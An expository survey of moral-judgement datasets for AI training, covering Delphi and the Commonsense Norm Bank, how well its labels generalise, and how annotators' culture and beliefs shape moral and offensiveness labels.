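Some label formats can mark actions as praiseworthy. Social Chemistry's scale goes up to "very good", and Jiminy Cricket gives saving a life its highest degree. A developer who wants an assistant to volunteer that it made a mistake nobody has noticed needs examples labelled as praiseworthy. A model trained on examples that are merely blameless may learn to do the minimum.

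### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

If every collection has gaps, combining several might close some of them. The main attempt to do this is the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection behind Delphi. These are its contents, based on the counts in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | 87% |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% |
| Scruples, pairs of actions | 28,296 | 2% |
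| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 2% |
| ETHICS, short everyday examples | 20,948 | 1% |

The Social Bias Inference Corpus consists of social media posts that crowd workers marked for offensiveness and other features. The Delphi researchers turned each post into an action, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", and labelled the action bad if the post was offensive or lewd.

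Much of the Norm Bank's size comes from rewording. For example, Social Chemistry includes the rule that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend. The researchers paired it with the answer "Yes, it's ok", then reversed it to "It's wrong to turn down trips" and paired that with "No, it's ok". Each of the Moral Stories produced 12 items. Each of its two actions appears alone, with the situation, and with the situation and the character's goal, and each version appears as a statement and as a question. The researchers also varied the grammar, for example by using both "eating pizza" and "ate pizza".

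The pool has less variety than its size suggests. Rewording helps a model cope with different phrasing, but it doesn't add situations. Social Chemistry's 1.4 million items all come from 104,000 situations. The sources also overlap. Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry, and Talat and colleagues note that all five collections got at least some of their situations from Reddit.

Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's language model T5. It was trained first on commonsense questions, then fine-tuned on the Norm Bank for about three days. It classifies the action in a given situation as good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a short judgement such as "It's rude".

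On Norm Bank examples kept out of training, crowd workers accepted 93 per cent of Delphi's written judgements and 83 per cent of those from GPT-3, which had 30 worked examples in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues later reported a score of 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on 1.4 million items from the same sources and could learn how their annotators tended to answer.

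Delphi also had trouble telling good conduct from conduct that is merely allowed, which the 93 per cent figure does not show. It was right 79.6 per cent of the time when it had to choose among all three classes, and 92.7 per cent when the researchers counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer. Nearly two thirds of its errors therefore came from confusing these two classes. Some of these are hardly mistakes, since it makes little difference whether eating an apple is good or discretionary. But if a developer used verdicts that merge the two classes as rewards, the model would have no reason to do more than avoid wrongdoing.

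### Questions from the public

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021 and let people ask it about anything. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later a form that users had to accept before asking a question.

Some of the failures involved situations that the Norm Bank barely covered. Delphi rated genocide as wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay. People who write rules about daily life don't weigh genocide against employment, so Delphi had few such examples, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* suggests that harmless-sounding additions could make it more likely to approve. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that becoming a robot was "bad" while becoming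 a cyborg was "acceptable". Delphi would also judge "being adopted", even though that isn't an action. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers admitting that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

Other failures are harder to attribute to poor coverage. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as unacceptable, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as acceptable. The situations in each case are nearly identical, so they would have counted as equally well covered under a measure of distance.

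The 93 per cent was a fair estimate for situations like those in the Norm Bank. The public asked about different situations, often deliberately, and any model open to the public will face users who look for its weak points.

### The dispute over Delphi's authority

Talat and colleagues doubt that better coverage would make the project work. They say it is unclear what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, or whether the Norm Bank is one. They also found that many of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral judgements. For example, its verdict that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy is health advice.

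Their main objection is to averaging. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can come very close, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. A moral question has no such answer, and the majority may simply share a prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most of the population holds in parts of Europe. A system that returns the majority's view as a verdict makes that view look correct, and users can't argue with it or hold anyone responsible for it. The crowd workers had no control over how the researchers used their answers.

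The Delphi researchers' defence draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for shared patterns, to filter out individual quirks. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* argues that this method is useful whether or not there are moral truths, because it may approach them if they exist and still describes what people believe if they don't. The alternative would be for computer scientists to choose the principles themselves, which the researchers considered inappropriate. The idea of using general principles to correct shared prejudices also comes from Rawls, who added it to his method in 1971.

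The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 makes narrower claims than the first paper, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. Jiang and colleagues now describe a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and they write that it "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide". This description answers much of the criticism of Delphi, but it doesn't settle what happens when somebody uses the predictions. The same paper cites a project in which three of Delphi's researchers and two colleagues used Delphi to steer agents in text games away from harmful actions. In that project, its verdicts determine what an agent ought to do, as Talat and colleagues had warned.

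### What more data changed

Delphi's researchers also measured how the amount of training data from the Norm Bank affected accuracy. With 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 1,400 items, accuracy was already 86.9 per cent. Using all the data, a thousand times as much, raised accuracy to 93.2 per cent, which roughly halved the errors.

Variety made a larger difference relative to the number of examples used. The researchers trained one model only on simple phrases such as "speaking", which make up about 7 per cent of the data. They trained another on a random 1 per cent of the data, which also included phrases with more context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model had a seventh as many examples but scored 89.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the first.

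Some of what Delphi learned carried over to other tests. The researchers fine-tuned both Delphi and the model it was built from, which had not seen the Norm Bank, on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. On the deontology part, which includes the duties of a role, Delphi answered 50 per cent of the groups of questions correctly and the other model 25 per cent. On the utilitarianism part, the scores were 85 and 80 per cent. Pooling everyday judgements evidently helped with duties.

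For the failures that the public had found, the researchers tried two other remedies. One was to add rules. For a question such as whether mass genocide is acceptable for the greater good, a system called Delphi-Hybrid works like this:

1. It rephrases the question and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part.
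3. It adds verdicts from written principles, such as "do not kill", which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
4. It drops the verdicts that conflict with the rest, keeping as many as it can, and takes a majority vote.

This raised accuracy on difficult questions from the public by 3.7 points and lowered accuracy on the Norm Bank by 2 points. This also lets a person see which verdicts led to the answer and correct a faulty one.

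The other remedy was to collect the missing examples. The researchers took 78,131 questions that people had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid annotators to correct the answers. Adding the resulting judgements, roughly 200,000 in all, produced Delphi+, which made about half as many errors as Delphi in a test of whether it recognised the same human rights for different groups. Its accuracy on the Norm Bank's two-way verdicts was almost unchanged, at 93.4 per cent compared with Delphi's 93.5, so that score did not reflect the improvement.

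## Cultural bias: whose norms the labels record

Pooling five collections gave Delphi many more situations, but most of the judgements still came from educated white Americans. Labels that fit these annotators' norms can be wrong for the person using the model. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) describes a guest who finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. Most American annotators would presumably approve, but the label for Egypt is "no" because a guest there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

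### Where culture enters a label

The people who write the situations decide what conduct the examples cover. *Goofus & Gallant* was written for American children, so its editors had little reason to show a boy leaving food on his plate or following the Indian custom of passing a dish with the right hand. Relabelling the strip in Cairo or Delhi might change some verdicts, but it wouldn't add scenes like these.

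The people who judge the situations also bring their own norms. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely white, college-educated American women in their thirties. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to rate some of the Social Chemistry situations again. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, which counts as bad, while men rated it −0.38, which counts as okay.

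Language and categories also affect the label. For the UniMoral dataset, Kumar and Jurgens (*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, 2025) machine-translated English dilemmas into five languages and checked the translations by hand. In one dilemma, a police officer, Kevin, must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. Chinese has different words for different kinds of cousin. The published Chinese version makes the suspect an older cousin through Kevin's father's brother, but the option to arrest him uses a word for cousins from another branch of the family. The difference could matter in a dilemma about duty to relatives.

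On the form, Kevin can either make the arrest or hold off and investigate further. Handing the case to a colleague isn't listed, although some annotators could suggest an alternative. Annotators also rated their choice against four principles: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and showing good character. Someone who chose out of loyalty to family would have to fit that into one of the four or record it in a separate question about what influenced them.

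### Whose judgements the labels match

Santy and colleagues measured how well existing labels match the judgements of different groups. They chose 300 Social Chemistry situations, favouring ones likely to divide opinion, and put them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. The 612 participants gave 11,294 ratings. For each group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each situation and correlated the averages with the original labels, Delphi's verdicts and GPT-4's verdicts. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

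| Where raters had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries, such as China and Japan | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

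Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models mostly match Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The results in their table fit this pattern less neatly. Delphi matched Baltic raters best, but that result is based on 140 ratings, or about eight people at the average of 18 ratings each.

The number of ratings also affects the correlations. English speakers gave about 28 ratings per situation, so their individual quirks largely cancelled out, while the African-Islamic group gave about one. A standard formula estimates how reliable an average of *k* ratings is, where *α* is the agreement between single raters:

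reliability = *kα* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*)

For English speakers, *α* was 0.51, which gives a reliability of 0.97 for 28 ratings and 0.51 for one. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so with only one rating per situation, the English speakers' correlation of 0.76 would have been about 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97), or 0.55. The African-Islamic group's correlation was 0.54, so much of the gap between the two groups could come from sample size.

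There is better evidence of a difference between native English speakers (0.76) and non-native speakers (0.62). The non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per situation, and a gap remains after correcting both figures for reliability (0.77 and 0.68). Social Chemistry seems to fit native English speakers better, at least on situations that divide opinion.

### Different labels within one country

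Recruiting from more countries won't capture all the disagreement, because people in the same country can judge the same text very differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 American crowd workers rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing.

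Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.33). Political conservatism also correlated with lower racism ratings (−0.44). The rater's race mattered less. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white raters scored them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

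People with more racist beliefs tended to give very slightly higher ratings to the harmless posts in African American English, with a correlation of 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Those with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

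These associations don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings, but they do mean that a developer could balance a panel by race and still get labels that depend heavily on its members' attitudes. Sap and colleagues also looked at Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

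### What the cross-cultural collections found

UniMoral has 488 dilemmas in each of six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some are variations on psychologists' classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and others come from Reddit. Three people judged each dilemma in each language, for a total of 8,784 judgements. The paper's text gives 5,256, apparently because it counts some dilemmas once instead of three times.

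All six language groups valued good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers stressed rights and gave more weight to sacred values, Spanish speakers stressed the good of the majority, Russian speakers leaned towards duty, and Chinese speakers gave more weight to politeness. No group had more than 113 participants, all recruited on Prolific, so these differences may partly reflect who signed up.

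Kumar and Jurgens also tested whether three small language models could predict which action a person would choose. Giving the models that person's answers to questionnaires about moral or cultural values didn't make their predictions significantly better than chance. So a developer can't assume that a cultural profile will replace asking people about the case itself.

Readers have more freedom when interpreting a story than when choosing between two actions. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, producing 588 morals, and a program scored how similar these were in meaning. Morals by people from different language groups had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised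 this by only 0.011 (*p* = 0.054). The study found no sign of a large gap between cultures, but with one novel per country and three readers per version, it could easily have missed subtler differences.

Morals written by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to people's morals than people's were to one another, but they varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the idea of justice in 12 of its 14 morals. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own culture. A developer who chose training examples by popularity would therefore tend to lose the less common interpretations of the stories.

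Wu and Piper also had models sort the morals into ten supposedly universal values, such as security, benevolence and power. In GPT-4o's sorting, 36 per cent of the human morals fitted none of the ten, compared with under 3 per cent of the models' morals. In Gemini's, the human figure was only 5 per cent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but in both the categories suited the models' morals better. People who label stories from a fixed list of values may therefore be unable to record some of what readers take from them.

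NormAd tests whether a model can apply a particular country's etiquette. Its 2,633 situations cover 75 countries and are based on the Cultural Atlas, an educational website. GPT-4 judged 88 per cent of them correctly when given the relevant rule, but the best models judged only 51 to 56 per cent correctly when given just the country. The stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on African-Islamic ones.

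*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 9,261 scenarios based on the same website. The table shows how often the models' free-form advice matched the documented norm, as judged by two other language models.

| What the prompt included | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
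| The country and its real norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models can evidently apply many norms that they don't apply by default. However, a false statement about a country's customs made their advice worse than no information did.

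The Cultural Atlas is a website that Australian organisations created to inform Australians. It describes only the dominant norms in each country, so a model that contradicts it may be wrong or may be describing a region or social class that the website leaves out.

Comparisons with surveys are more favourable. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with answers to moral questions in the World Values Survey, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. But correlation ignores any constant difference, so a model two points more permissive than the public on every question in every country would still score 1. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and found that their verdicts changed substantially with the language. Their reasoning changed less and only partly matched the norms of the communities concerned.

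### Recruiting a wider range of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of two large projects that have collected preferences between chatbot answers from a more varied group of people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about personal values or controversial subjects, and scored the answers. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. However, the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

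The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 people were very noisy. People within the same country also disagreed a lot. When Americans saw the model they collectively liked best alongside up to three others, they chose it only 45 per cent of the time.

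Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups of Americans choosing one model for everybody. On average, the models chosen by groups of 100 white people suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative groups of 100. But the white groups' choices left non-white people worse off, which the overall average did not show.

Meta's Community Alignment project started with a survey of 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Participants saw everyday requests with answers that reflected different values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, might prefer comfort that draws on religious faith or comfort that doesn't mention it. People's preferences differed widely within every country. The 21 models the researchers tested almost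 always gave secular answers that stressed personal choice, and their English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all four are secular, a religious rater can't express a preference for a religious one, however carefully the developer recruited her. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, a traditional answer appeared in 15 per cent of sets on average. When they had the model write all four together and told it to represent diverse values, the average rose to 60 per cent.

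They used that method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can keep the full distribution of opinion on those prompts.

### Did training change the models' judgements?

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of candidate answers matters by training Llama models on PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o replaced the raters and always picked the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Training on answers sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, made the Llama models express that value only a little more. But models trained on answers written to be diverse beat the original model in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

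GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues did not use the human choices in Community Alignment for this test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a preference if the answers differ enough to reveal it. It does not show that religious users in India or Brazil would like the result.

Arif and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist false claims about a country's norms, using examples in which the prompt states a false norm and the answer follows the documented one. After training, 85 to 93 per cent of answers followed the documented norm despite a false claim, compared with 16 to 43 per cent before. The models also improved on countries missing from the training data, but did slightly worse when the stated norm was true.

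This would help a user whose search results contain a stereotype, but it could hurt one whose family really does things differently. A Thai manager who says her team prefers blunt criticism might get advice based on the Cultural Atlas's claim that Thais avoid it. That advice would have counted as a success in the experiment, which measured agreement with the documented norm.

### Whose values to train on

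Training models on a single set of norms for everyone would protect people from local prejudice, since a landlord who wanted help turning away Roma tenants would be refused in every country. The similarity of the story morals across cultures also suggests that people have a good deal in common. But developers can easily mistake their own norms for universal ones. The models that fell back on Anglophone etiquette did so even though nobody had chosen it as a standard for the world.

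Supporters of shared norms can answer that the list should be short, covering torture and fraud but not table manners. This largely meets the objection, but it leaves many questions open. For example, a ban on torture doesn't help a model advise a son whose parents expect him to turn down a job abroad and stay to look after them.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, object that a single model applies one population's values in every country. They propose steering the model towards each country's preferences as it answers, without retraining, and report that this improved its scores on NormAd and moved its answers closer to those in opinion surveys. Santy and colleagues also see value in specialised datasets for cultures that the main datasets neglect.

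However, people within a country hold different values, as the Community Alignment survey found in all five countries it covered. An "Indian" setting would apply the majority's norms to every Indian, including minorities whom those norms disadvantage. Rao and colleagues would let users state their own values or opt out of cultural adaptation. They also warn that too much adaptation could seem manipulative or deepen hostility between groups.

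Local labels can also accurately record a community's prejudices. If most raters in a community held the racist beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured, a model trained on their labels would learn to treat racist posts as acceptable. Letting users choose their own norms doesn't solve this, because users can choose prejudiced norms too.

A defender of local settings can distinguish between describing a norm and acting on it. A model could tell a couple that many families in a region oppose marriage between religions, but refuse to help a relative break them up. Somebody has to decide which norms the model should follow and which it should only describe, so local settings still need some shared limits.

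Public deliberation would let citizens set those limits. Unlike raters who choose answers alone, they would hear from people a norm harms and have to give reasons for their own views. Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may lead to different results from asking people one at a time. Anthropic tried a limited version in 2023, when it trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed online. The process was closer to a poll than a deliberation, because participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them.

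Discussion can also spread a majority's prejudice. The experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that people can waver merely on learning that they are in the minority. The outcome also depends on who takes part, as it did with the all-white groups in PRISM. Organisers can reserve places for minorities and publish the reasons for each decision, so that people who disagree can challenge those reasons. But Kirk and colleagues point out that participation works only if developers act on what people tell them, and that those who give feedback rarely share in the profits.
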